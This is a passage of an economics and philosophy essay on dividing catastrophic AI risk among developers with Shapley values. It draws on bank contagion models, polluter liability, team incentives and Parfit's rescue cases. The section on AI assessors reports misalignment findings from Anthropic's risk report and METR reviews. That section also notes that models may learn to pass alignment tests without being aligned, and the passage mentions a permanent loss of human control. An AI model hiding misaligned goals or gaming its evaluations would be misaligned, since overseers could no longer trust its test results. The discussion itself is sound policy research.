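An assessor with limited time should therefore concentrate on the total, each of the ten developers alone, and the ten coalitions that leave out one developer. Mistakes about any single coalition of intermediate size have little effect on the charges. If all 1,023 estimates had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, the error in a developer's charge would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points.

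But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the assessor would normally calculate all the coalition risks from one model. Take the earlier case of three developers who each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and suppose the assessor treats the chances as independent. In fact, A and B rely on the same safety technique, which either works for both or fails for both:

| | Risk of A and B together | Total risk | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge |
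|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 19% | 27.1% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| A and B share a technique | 10% | 19% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.3 |

The assessor correctly estimated the risk from each developer alone, but assigned A and B nearly twice their correct shares. More evidence about any single developer would not have corrected this error.

### Estimating the risk of every set of banks

Economists have come closest to estimating real coalition risks in their work on financial crises. Tarashev and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, use a standard model of credit losses. It represents the value of a bank's assets as

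V = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where M is a shock that hits every bank and Z is a shock that hits only this one. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how exposed the bank is to the common shock. The bank fails if V falls below a threshold, which the economists set to match the bank's estimated probability of default. Its creditors then lose 55% of what it owes them.

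To find v(S) for a set of banks S, a computer draws the shocks at random many times and works out which banks fail each time. It adds up the losses from only the failed banks in S. v(S) is the average of these totals over the worst 0.2% of outcomes for S. Banks in this model don't cause one another to fail, so every set can use the same simulated shocks.

Tarashev and colleagues applied the method to 20 large international institutions. They measured each institution's size by its liabilities. They took default probabilities and exposures to the common shock from the credit-risk firm Moody's KMV, which had estimated them for the end of 2007 from share prices. From these 60 numbers, three per institution, the model computes more than a million coalition risks.

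No single characteristic predicted the charges well. The largest institution had the largest charge, but one of the smallest had the fourth-largest. That small institution also had little exposure to the common shock, but its probability of default was comparatively high.

In simulations where banks differed only in size, charges rose faster than size did. In the earlier simulation with three big banks and 25 small ones, each big bank was between five and six times as large as a small one, but its charge was about 18 times as high. In another, with ten banks, the largest was about five times the size of the smallest and had nearly ten times the charge.

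This happens because big banks contribute disproportionately to the worst outcomes. If the economists had instead allocated the average loss across all outcomes, two banks with the same default probability would have had charges exactly proportional to their size. The finding is therefore a poor argument for charging large AI developers more than in proportion to their size, unless the authority also measures risk by the worst outcomes.

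Exposure to the common shock also affected a bank's share of the risk, because banks that fail together make the worst outcomes worse. In a simulation with two groups of ten equally large banks, raising one group's exposure from 0.3 to 0.7 raised its share from 44% to 60%. A common weakness instead lowered the charges for developers A and B above, because two developers that fail together can cause fewer separate catastrophes.

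Tarashev and colleagues caution that market prices, though easy to obtain and based on many investors' judgements, tend to be especially buoyant while financial vulnerabilities are building up. Their default probabilities from the end of 2007, the year before the crisis peaked, may therefore have been too low. Bank supervisors have information that investors lack, but they had not yet developed tools to estimate common exposures from balance sheets.

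### Banks that can bring one another down

Drehmann and Tarashev added loans between banks to the model, so that one bank's failure can cause another's. A bank's losses then depend on which other banks are in the set, so they had to trace the chain of failures separately for each set. They did this for every set that can be formed from 20 large banks, more than one million in all, using balance sheets from the end of 2009 and a million random draws of the shocks.

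The loans between banks raised the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes from 3.2% of the system's size to 4.3%. But Drehmann and Tarashev didn't know who had lent to whom, because banks publish only their total lending to and borrowing from other banks. They compared two possible networks with the same totals, one that spread each bank's loans as evenly as possible and one that concentrated them in a few large links:

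| | Loans spread evenly | Loans concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 4.30% | 4.37% |
| Bank K's charge | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Bank C's charge | 0.09% | 0.12% |

The total hardly changed, while bank K's charge rose by two thirds. An assessor could therefore estimate the total risk well and still divide it badly. Bank C's charge rose by about a third even though C became slightly less likely to fail through contagion. C was a heavy borrower, and its failure would do more damage to other banks in the concentrated network.

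The definition of a bank's absence, which had a large effect in the nine-bank simulation, also affected the charges for these 20 banks. When excluding a bank also removed its loans, bank E, an important source of contagion, had a charge of 0.27%. When every bank stayed in operation and the assessor counted only losses to each bank's own customers, E's charge was 0.20%. With the second definition, the charge for bank R, which was vulnerable to the failure of banks it had lent to, rose from 0.13% to 0.19%.

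### The bank that tips the system

*Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012), a Bank of England working paper, avoids estimating the size of losses. In its model, a crisis happens when the failed banks' combined assets exceed a threshold, so v(S) is 1 if the combined assets of the banks in S exceed it and 0 otherwise.

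The method also doesn't assume that every order of failure is equally likely. If two banks hold the same assets but one has more capital to absorb losses, the stronger bank shouldn't fail first. For each type of shock, the method ranks the banks by how quickly they would fail, given their assets and capital. The bank whose failure takes the total over the threshold scores one, and the others score zero. A bank's share of the risk is its average score over all types of shock.

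Suppose three equally large banks have the same ratio of assets to capital. Bank 1 holds only domestic assets, bank 2 only foreign assets, and bank 3 half of each. A crisis happens when two banks fail. Bank 1 fails first if a shock mainly hits domestic assets, and bank 2 fails first if it mainly hits foreign assets. Bank 3 fails second in both cases, so its failure always triggers the crisis and it is assigned all the risk. The ordinary Shapley value would assign each bank a third.

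This is an odd result if the aim is to divide responsibility, because a crisis also requires bank 1 or bank 2 to fail. It makes more sense if the aim is to find the failures most likely to trigger a costly bailout, which is the purpose Garratt and colleagues emphasise. An AI regulator could similarly rule out implausible orders, but it would then need to estimate how likely each remaining order is, as well as the coalition risks.

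### What regulators used instead

None of these studies reports that a regulator has adopted its method. Garratt and colleagues used only simple examples and left applying the method to bank data for later work. Their paper did not represent Bank of England policy.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, chose a simpler method in 2011. It scores banks on their size, complexity, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, and how hard it would be to replace their services. It then sorts the most important banks into a few groups, and banks in higher groups need more capital. This method doesn't require estimating the risk from hypothetical sets of banks.

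### What AI assessors have

An assessor of AI risk lacks most of the data that made the bank studies possible. Banks have failed many times, their balance sheets cap creditors' losses, and their share prices contain information about the chance of failure. An AI company's share price is a much worse guide to catastrophic risk, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however many people a catastrophe kills.

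Nobody can directly observe any coalition's risk, not even the full coalition's, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a probability.

The closest substitutes are the companies' own risk assessments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions about misalignment in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If they did, it thinks catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

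An assessor would have to turn these words into numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means a probability between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 30% to 50% chance that mitigation fails. The chance that the misalignment exists and mitigation fails is then between 0.3% and 2.5%, an eightfold range.

Outside reviewers also disagree with Anthropic about how strong its evidence is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect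 a higher risk. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, an estimate based on one model could be badly out of date by the next release.

The reviewers were equally cautious about AI systems that automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had rated this risk very low in February, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported that rating.

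Better access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Estimating coalition risks would require this kind of evidence from every company at once, so the assessor would probably have to be a public authority with the power to demand it and a duty to keep it secret.

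Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI.

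Even ten excellent risk reports would supply at most ten of the 1,023 coalition risks. Each would describe one company's systems in a world where its competitors exist, so for misuse it might not give the company's standalone risk. The reports also wouldn't show how the risks are correlated. Bank economists estimate common exposures from share prices, but an AI assessor would have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

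### The information objection

Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that computing the Shapley value often requires more information than anyone has. They are writing about charities, but the objection applies to any joint outcome with an unknown tipping point.

In one of Côté and Steuwer's examples, two farmers lift a rock that neither could lift alone. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, which is easy to work out because everyone knows the job takes exactly two people. Campaigns against oppressive customs have no such known threshold. Foot-binding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough people had abandoned it, but nobody could have known in advance how many would be enough. Past cases are of limited help because customs and local conditions vary. Côté and Steuwer argue that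 without knowing the tipping point, a donor can't know what the hypothetical coalitions would achieve and so can't calculate the Shapley value.

The objection is strongest against precise charges. It also affects the Shapley value more than the last-in and standalone charges, which require fewer coalition risks (11 and 10, respectively, with ten developers).

But an assessor who doesn't know the tipping point may still know something about the shares. If all the developers are interchangeable, they have equal shares wherever the tipping point is. If they differ, the assessor can calculate the shares for each possibility. In the earlier example of the salmon pond, firm 1 pours in 50 units of chemicals and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. If nobody knows how much pollution kills the fish, the possible shares are:

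| Amount that must be exceeded to kill the fish | Firm 1's share | Share of firm 2 and of firm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 units | 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| 30 to just under 50 | 2/3 | 1/6 each |
| 50 to just under 60 | 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| 60 to just under 80 | 2/3 | 1/6 each |
| 80 to just under 110 | 1/3 | 1/3 each |

Firm 1's share is always between a third and two thirds, and never smaller than either other firm's. If every threshold from 0 to 110 units is equally likely, the assessor can average the results because the Shapley value is additive. Firm 1's share is then 45%, equal to its share of the pollution. An assessor with no idea where the threshold lies could reasonably start from this figure, although treating all thresholds as equally likely is itself an assumption.

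Shares can also be more reliable than the risk estimates used to calculate them. If an assessor has underestimated every coalition risk by a factor of three, each developer's charge is too low by the same factor, but its share of the total is correct. The eightfold uncertainty about a single company's risk would therefore affect the shares less if it came mostly from doubts that apply equally to all companies, such as how often misaligned models would cause a catastrophe.

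The ranking of developers by charge may stay the same even when errors make the charges very uncertain. Suppose each of the seven coalition risks in the 30/20/10 example could be off by up to 3 percentage points. Each charge could then be off by up to 5 points, so A's would lie between 20.7 and 30.7 points, B's between 11.2 and 21.2, and C's between 2.7 and 12.7. A's range overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, but the errors that lower A's charge most don't also raise B's charge most. With errors of up to 3 points in the coalition risks, A's charge always exceeds B's by at least 3.5 points, and B's exceeds C's by at least 2.5.

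An assessor who is confident that the risk is submodular can also use the last-in charge and the standalone charge as lower and upper limits on each Shapley charge. For ten developers, finding all these limits takes 21 coalition risks. The limits are useful when developers overlap only a little. They don't help with interchangeable developers who could each create a 6% risk alone, because they then run from zero to 6 points.

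Tarashev and colleagues recommend not relying too heavily on exact figures, even after averaging the results of several models. They suggest sorting institutions into a few broad categories, as credit-rating agencies do. But charges based on broad categories may not add up to the total risk. If the authority in the 30/20/10 example charged each developer the midpoint of a ten-point band, the charges would be 25, 15 and 5 points, or 4.6 points less than the total risk. The authority could scale the charges up to match the total, but C's share would then be 11% instead of 15.5%. A developer near the edge of a band would also have a strong reason to dispute a small difference in its estimated risk.

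Coarse shares are least useful when the assessor doesn't know which developers matter. In the earlier example with one essential supplier and seven substitutes, the supplier's charge should be 5.25 points and each substitute's about 0.11. If all eight companies seem equally likely to be the essential one, each is charged the average, 0.75 points. That is seven times what a substitute should be charged and one seventh of what the essential supplier should be charged.

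## Whether Shapley charges give developers the right reasons to act

If an authority could estimate the risk from every coalition and charge each developer accordingly, developers would try to reduce their charges, but that wouldn't necessarily lead them to make good decisions. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) warns against using the Shapley value without first deciding whether its purpose is to coordinate a group, reward or punish someone, create incentives, or attribute a result to its contributors. Shapley's axioms concern attribution, and none of them accounts for what a developer could have done instead or what it would have given up by doing so.

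### Two polluters and a river

Lando and Schweizer study incentives through an example of two firms whose pollution kills fish in a river. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and either firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49 units. The total cost, including the value of the dead fish, is lowest when both firms avoid polluting, at 98 units. It is 100 if neither does and 119 if only one does.

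A firm that takes care owes nothing, and a firm that pollutes alone owes 70. The last-in and Shapley charges differ only when both firms pollute:

| What A does | A's cost with last-in charges | A's cost with Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 49 | 49 |
| Pollutes while B takes care | 70 | 70 |
| Pollutes while B pollutes | 30 | 50 |

With last-in charges, A's best choice depends on B. If B takes care, A would owe 70 for polluting, so A takes care too. If B pollutes, polluting costs A only 30, so A pollutes. The same is true for B, so both firms polluting is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The firms then pay 60 together for 100 dead fish. With Shapley charges, A would owe at least 50 for polluting, so taking care is cheaper whatever B does.

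The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that, under last-in charges, both firms taking care is always an equilibrium. The conventional view was therefore that courts had no economic reason to go beyond the but-for test. Lando and Schweizer later showed that a bad equilibrium can exist alongside the good one.

It is hard to predict which of the two outcomes the firms would reach. Both would save money in the bad outcome, but a firm that polluted while the other took care would owe 70. Lando and Schweizer cite an experiment with a similar game, in which most people made the inefficient choice at first and moved towards the efficient one only over repeated rounds. AI developers may not get enough rounds to learn this way, because a catastrophe could destroy them.

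The bad equilibrium may disappear if accidents are rare and independent, because two firms would seldom cause accidents at the same time. It is more likely to persist if the risks are highly correlated, as when developers rely on the same safety technique.

### The compensation principle

Lando and Schweizer explain the result with what they call the compensation principle. If firms that take due care owe nothing, and the charges always cover at least the harm beyond what would remain if everyone took due care, then every equilibrium is efficient, meaning it minimises the combined cost of precautions and harm.

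The proof starts from the fact that, in an equilibrium, no firm would gain by switching to due care. Each firm's precautions and charges together therefore cost it at most what due care would. It follows that all the firms' precautions and charges together cost no more than due care by everyone. Since the charges cover the extra harm, the precautions and the harm together also cost no more than they would if everyone took due care, which is by definition the lowest possible cost.

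Shapley charges always meet this condition. Last-in charges also meet it when harm is supermodular, and Lando and Schweizer prove that they are safe to use in that case. Last-in charges do not meet it in the fish example, where harm is submodular.

The principle doesn't favour the Shapley value over other ways of dividing the whole harm. Suppose a court charged A 90 and B 10 whenever both polluted. B would pollute if A did, but A would rather pay 49 for care. B would then be the only polluter and owe 70, so B would take care as well. The Shapley charges are more practical in this example because each firm can see that care is cheaper without predicting what the other will do.

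The principle depends on a correct standard of care. Due care means the precautions that minimise the total cost, so an authority needs to know what care would cost each developer and how much harm would result from every combination of careful and careless conduct. For some AI systems, due care might mean not building the system at all.

Timing creates another difficulty, because Lando and Schweizer assume that each firm acts without knowing the other's choice. Suppose B has already polluted and A knows it. Care would now cost A 49 and save only 30 fish, so it is no longer clear that A should have to take it. Lando and Schweizer leave open whether the standard should change for the firm that acts second, but note that holding the first firm liable can be enough. If an authority relaxed the standard for A and didn't hold B liable, each firm would have a reason to wait for the other to pollute.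 The competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks carry a similar danger.

### Charging without a standard of care

An authority that can't set a standard of care could instead impose strict liability, which charges developers for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Shapley charges can then lead developers to make the wrong decision.

Suppose the fish die as before, but care costs A 40 and B 200:

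| Who takes care | Cost of care | Value of dead fish | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| B only | 200 | 70 | 270 |
| Both | 240 | 0 | 240 |

B will pollute because it never owes more than 70. A's care would then save only 30 fish, which doesn't justify its cost of 40. But A's Shapley charge for polluting is 50, so A spends the 40 on care to avoid it, and the total cost of harm and care rises from 100 to 110. With a last-in charge of 30, A would pollute, which is the right choice here. But the two last-in charges together recover only 60 of the 100 units of harm.

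Lando and Schweizer's rule would avoid this mistake. An authority that knew the costs would see that neither firm should take care, so neither would be negligent or owe anything, and the owner of the fish would bear the whole loss.

Strict Shapley charges can also be too low. Suppose 100 fish die only if both firms pollute, and care costs A 60 and B 200. A should take care, because spending 60 would save all the fish. But the Shapley charge is 50 for each firm, so A pollutes. Its last-in charge of 100 would lead it to take care.

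A last-in charge gives a firm the right incentive in these choices, and in smaller improvements too, because the firm pays for exactly the difference its own conduct makes. In the 30/20/10 example, A's cut to 10% lowered its Shapley charge by 17.1 percentage points, but it would lower its last-in charge by 14.4, the same amount by which the total risk falls. If the authority charged $1 billion per point under the Shapley rule, A would be willing to spend up to $17.1 billion on a reduction in risk that the authority values at $14.4 billion.

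Last-in charges therefore lead each firm to the right choice given what the others are doing, but they can leave them all in a bad equilibrium. Strict Shapley charges remove the bad equilibrium in the original fish example but lead A to waste money when B will pollute anyway.

An authority could try to combine the two by charging last-in charges and recovering the rest through a fixed levy. In the example where care costs A 40 and B 200, it could charge each firm 30 for polluting, plus a levy of 20 owed whether or not the firm pollutes. A would still pollute, as it should, and the payments would sum to 100. But the payments equal the harm only if the authority correctly predicts who will pollute. If A took care after all, B would owe 70 for polluting and, with the levies, the authority would collect 110 for 70 dead fish.

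### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

Economists studying teamwork found a general conflict between making shares add up exactly to the total and giving people good incentives. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom 1982) analyzes people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works. It shows that if the team always divides exactly what it produces among its members, no method of division can make the efficient level of effort an equilibrium.

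Suppose two partners each produce one unit of output per unit of effort, and effort a is as bad for a partner as losing a²/2 units of output. The efficient effort is 1 each, because beyond that point the burden of more effort exceeds the output it adds. If the partners split the output equally, each keeps only half of what extra effort produces, and so stops at an effort of 1/2. Their combined output minus the burden of effort is then 0.75 instead of 1.

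Unequal shares don't solve the problem. Each partner has the right incentive only if they lose a full dollar whenever the team produces a dollar less. With two partners, total pay would have to fall by two dollars when output falls by one. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. Since nobody knows who slacked, a fall in output must cost every member at least what that member could have gained by slacking. If total pay must equal output, it can't fall far enough to impose all these losses at once.

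The conflict disappears if the team doesn't have to share out all of its output. In the example, each partner could receive 0.9 if total output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. Both working at the efficient level is then an equilibrium, but 0.2 of the output goes to neither partner. Holmstrom concluded that a team needs an outsider to run an incentive scheme that doesn't balance the budget, and suggested that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

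An authority that knew the total risk but not how careful each developer had been would face the same conflict. It could charge every developer for any increase in the total. This would give each developer a full incentive to be careful, but the charges would sum to several times the increase. The theorem does not apply to Lando and Schweizer's rule because the authority can see who was careless. If only one developer falls below the standard, that developer pays for all the extra harm and the others pay nothing.

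### The smallest worst-case loss

Moulin and Shenker found a reason to prefer the Shapley value among rules that recover the exact cost. An authority could use their method with the two polluters if it knew how many fish would die in each case but not what care would cost each firm. It would first offer each firm the right to pollute for 50. If one firm declined because care was cheaper, it would offer the other the right to pollute alone for 70.

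This can lead to a bad decision, but the loss is limited. At worst, a firm spends just under 50 on care to save 30 fish, wasting just under 20. Suppose the authority instead used a fixed order, with B paying 70 and A paying 30 when both pollute. These payments also sum to 100, but B might spend almost 70 to save 30 fish, wasting almost 40.

In *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs*, Moulin and Shenker (2001) prove the general result for rules that recover the exact cost and under which no group can gain by jointly misreporting what the service is worth to them. Among these rules, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss. They don't assume that equal players should pay equal amounts, so their result supports the Shapley value without appealing to fairness.

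The rule that always serves the right people is much easier for a group to manipulate. In the earlier example of a $6 network connection, neither person would pay anything if both claimed the connection was worth $6 to them.

The guarantee covers only the worst case, so an authority that knew more about the costs might do better with another division. For example, when taking care costs A 40 and B 200, the fixed order above recovers the full 100 and leads both firms to the right choice, although it charges B more than twice as much as A for identical pollution.

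Norman (2022), in *Strategyproof Explainable AI*, applies this theory to harm from algorithms. The main example is pricing software that learns to keep prices high. A regulator would tax firms for the harmful features of their algorithms, such as a response to recent price cuts, according to each feature's Shapley value. Other researchers had shown that firms can hide what drives an algorithm's output from the tools regulators might use to inspect it. Norman argues that the tax would give firms no reason to do this and would have the smallest worst-case loss.

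These results assume that the regulator knows how much harm every combination of features causes, that extra features never reduce the harm, and that the harm is submodular. The first assumption is doubtful when firms hide features, since hiding a dangerous one could distort the regulator's estimate of the harm. This assumption is even harder to satisfy for catastrophic risk. Submodularity excludes cases where AI systems are dangerous only in combination.

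### Parfit's rescue missions

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether people should base their decisions on their shares. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against what he calls the share-of-the-total view, on which each person who helps to produce a benefit produces an equal part of it.

In his First Rescue Mission, 100 miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. Four others are ready to do this without you. If you join them, your share is 20 lives. You could instead save ten other people by yourself, but your share would be only ten. On the view in question, you should therefore join the four, and the ten people die needlessly.

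In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, saving 100 miners takes four people on a platform, and only you and three others are available. You could instead save 50 people elsewhere. If you count only your share of the miners' rescue, which is 25 lives, you should leave to save the 50, and the 100 miners die. Parfit concludes that the act that benefits people most is the one that leaves people best off overall, even if other people's acts contribute to the result.

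Sempere replies that the Shapley value gives the right answer in both cases. This depends on how one calculates it:

| Your choice | Lives saved in total | Your Shapley value, from what people actually do | Your Shapley value, by Sempere's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission: join the platform | 100 | 20 | 26 |
| First mission: save the ten | 110 | 10 | 28 |
| Second mission: join the platform | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
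| Second mission: save the fifty | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Sempere's method values each smaller group by what it could achieve, including the people you could save elsewhere. Your decision then changes only the value of the full group. With five people, that value has a weight of one fifth in your Shapley value, so saving ten more people in total raises your Shapley value by two. The method recommends whatever saves the most lives because it compares the same totals as Parfit does, divided by the number of people.

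The actual-conduct method involves exactly the mistakes Parfit describes. An authority would normally use this method, since it would calculate charges from the models developers have actually built. Firm A makes the same kind of mistake when it spends 40 to avoid a charge of 50 and saves only 30 fish.

Parfit argues that people can act wrongly by jointly causing harm, even if none of them individually makes a difference. In one of his cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but together they kill the victim, so Parfit concludes that both act wrongly. He defines the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders. The Shapley value assigns each shooter half a death. With ten shooters, each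 share would fall to a tenth, but Parfit's case for saying that each acts wrongly would be just as strong.

He also warns against ignoring tiny probabilities when the stakes are enormous. A nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and an AI company should be equally careful about calling its marginal risk negligible. A last-in charge of one in 100,000 for a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

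### Can other people's choices be taken as given?

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection in a forum comment that Sempere quotes. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and would produce 15 units of good, while each donor could instead fund a separate project worth 10 units. If both donors are still deciding, they should fund the separate projects, which produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value supports this, since each donor's share of the joint project is only 7.5. But if one donor has already paid for the joint project, the other would produce 15 units by completing it and only 10 by funding a separate project. A simple use of the Shapley value would still credit the second donor with only 7.5 units for completing the joint project, and so would wrongly favor the separate one.

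Ord suggests counting people as players only while their decisions are still "live". The background then includes people who have already committed, as well as someone who hasn't yet decided but will predictably choose the joint project for family reasons.

Sempere answers that this would make a donor easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted money for a favourite project could commit to it first, and Ord's donor would feel obliged to complete it. Everyone would then rush to commit first. Sempere traces the disagreement to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Ord's approach fits causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes and treats choices already made as fixed. Sempere prefers theories that evaluate the general policy behind an act, because other people may predict the policy and respond to it. Sempere concedes that those theories also have counterintuitive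 results, and suggests that people include whichever players their own decision theory implies they should.

Another participant in the debate agreed with Ord about the principle but thought that large donors seldom face settled choices. Large donors make grants every year and other donors adjust in response, so a donor that thinks it is moving last is usually in a repeated game.

### A model that rivals will train anyway

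Suppose developer A is deciding whether to train a dangerous model, and its competitors B and C are about to train equivalent ones. The total risk will be 6% whether one, two or all three of the models are trained. If A trains its model, its Shapley charge will be 2 percentage points and its last-in charge will be zero.

On Parfit's view, A should not think that holding back would reduce the risk by 2 points, because it would not reduce the risk at all. If A's staff could do useful safety work instead, A should compare the results of that work with whatever good the model would do. But A may still act wrongly by training the model, as one of three developers who create the risk together. Parfit adds that someone who has made the best individual choice should also ask whether a group could do better, and whether they could have persuaded the group. If A could have negotiated a joint pause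 and didn't try, its last-in charge does not excuse it.

The charges under Ord's approach depend on whether B and C have really committed. If they have, A is the only player left, and its Shapley charge is zero, the same as its last-in charge. If all three are still deciding, each is responsible for 2 points, and they have good reason to decide together.

Sempere's worry about manipulation takes a different form here. A donor gains by committing first, but a redundant developer gains by appearing to come last, because the risk then counts as already present when it arrives. Each developer would therefore like the others to seem certain to go ahead. If B announces that it will train its model whatever happens, A and C can use that as an excuse to train theirs, and their announcements give B the same excuse.

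The argument from repeated rounds seems especially relevant because AI companies release new models every few months. B and C may have settled their plans for this model but not for the next one. Suppose a pause by A would have a 20% chance of persuading both competitors to join it in skipping the next generation, which would otherwise add another 6 points of risk. The pause would therefore reduce expected risk by 1.2 points. A's last-in charge for the current model leaves out this effect, and its Shapley charge of 2 points is close to 1.2 only by coincidence.

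A pause could also make things worse, as Anthropic argues. In the earlier example, developer G lowered the total risk by 1 point by making its competitors safer, but its Shapley charge was still 0.5 points. If G left the market to avoid the charge, the risk would rise. A developer deciding whether to pause or leave needs a forecast of how its competitors would respond, but an authority can divide the risk without making that forecast.

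### Harm that no company could pay for

So far, each firm could pay whatever it owed. Suppose instead that neither firm has more than 40 units of money. Care costs 49, but a firm that pollutes pays at most 40, so both firms pollute whichever method the authority uses. The compensation principle fails because the firms can't pay for the full harm.

Catastrophic harm could far exceed any company's resources. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If A and B had released interchangeable models that made an equally costly pandemic possible, each would have a Shapley charge of $8 trillion. If each company could pay at most $1 trillion, seven eighths of its charge would go unpaid, and a standalone charge of $16 trillion would produce the same payment. Neither company would have a financial reason to prefer a $2 trillion catastrophe to a $16 trillion one, since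 either would bankrupt it. After a permanent loss of human control, there might be no court to collect the charges.

The method of division still matters a little, because any large Shapley charge would take everything a company has, while its last-in charge could be zero. The proposal for shared residual liability would raise more money by making other AI companies cover the shortfall, but four companies with $1 trillion each could still pay only a quarter of the damage.

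An authority could instead charge developers in advance for the risk they create. If A and B together created a 0.01% chance of the $16 trillion pandemic, the expected harm would be $1.6 billion, and each company's Shapley charge would be $800 million. A large company could pay that. If each company expected to gain $700 million from its model, both would withdraw. This would be the right outcome, since the two models would bring in $1.4 billion but cause $1.6 billion of expected harm. With last-in charges, each would owe nothing as long as the other stayed, and both could go ahead.

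At a 6% risk, the expected harm would be $960 billion and each company would owe $480 billion. Few companies could pay that, but an authority that charged them in advance could refuse to let a company proceed until it paid. Stopping companies that can't pay would prevent the risk, whereas charging them after a catastrophe would only leave the victims without compensation.

If developers could pay any amount, and a court could work out afterwards what every coalition would have caused, a developer's expected charge would be the same whether it was set before or after a catastrophe. By the additivity axiom, its charge for the expected harm is the average of its charges across all possible outcomes. In practice, a court may know much more than a regulator did beforehand, such as which model an attacker used and which company ignored a warning. The regulator has to rely on estimates, and if no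 catastrophe happens, it may never learn whether they were right.

Errors that barely affect the division of risk can therefore greatly affect incentives. If a regulator underestimated every coalition risk by a factor of three, the shares would still be correct, but A and B would owe $267 million each instead of $800 million. Each stands to gain $700 million from its model, so each would pay the charge and go ahead.
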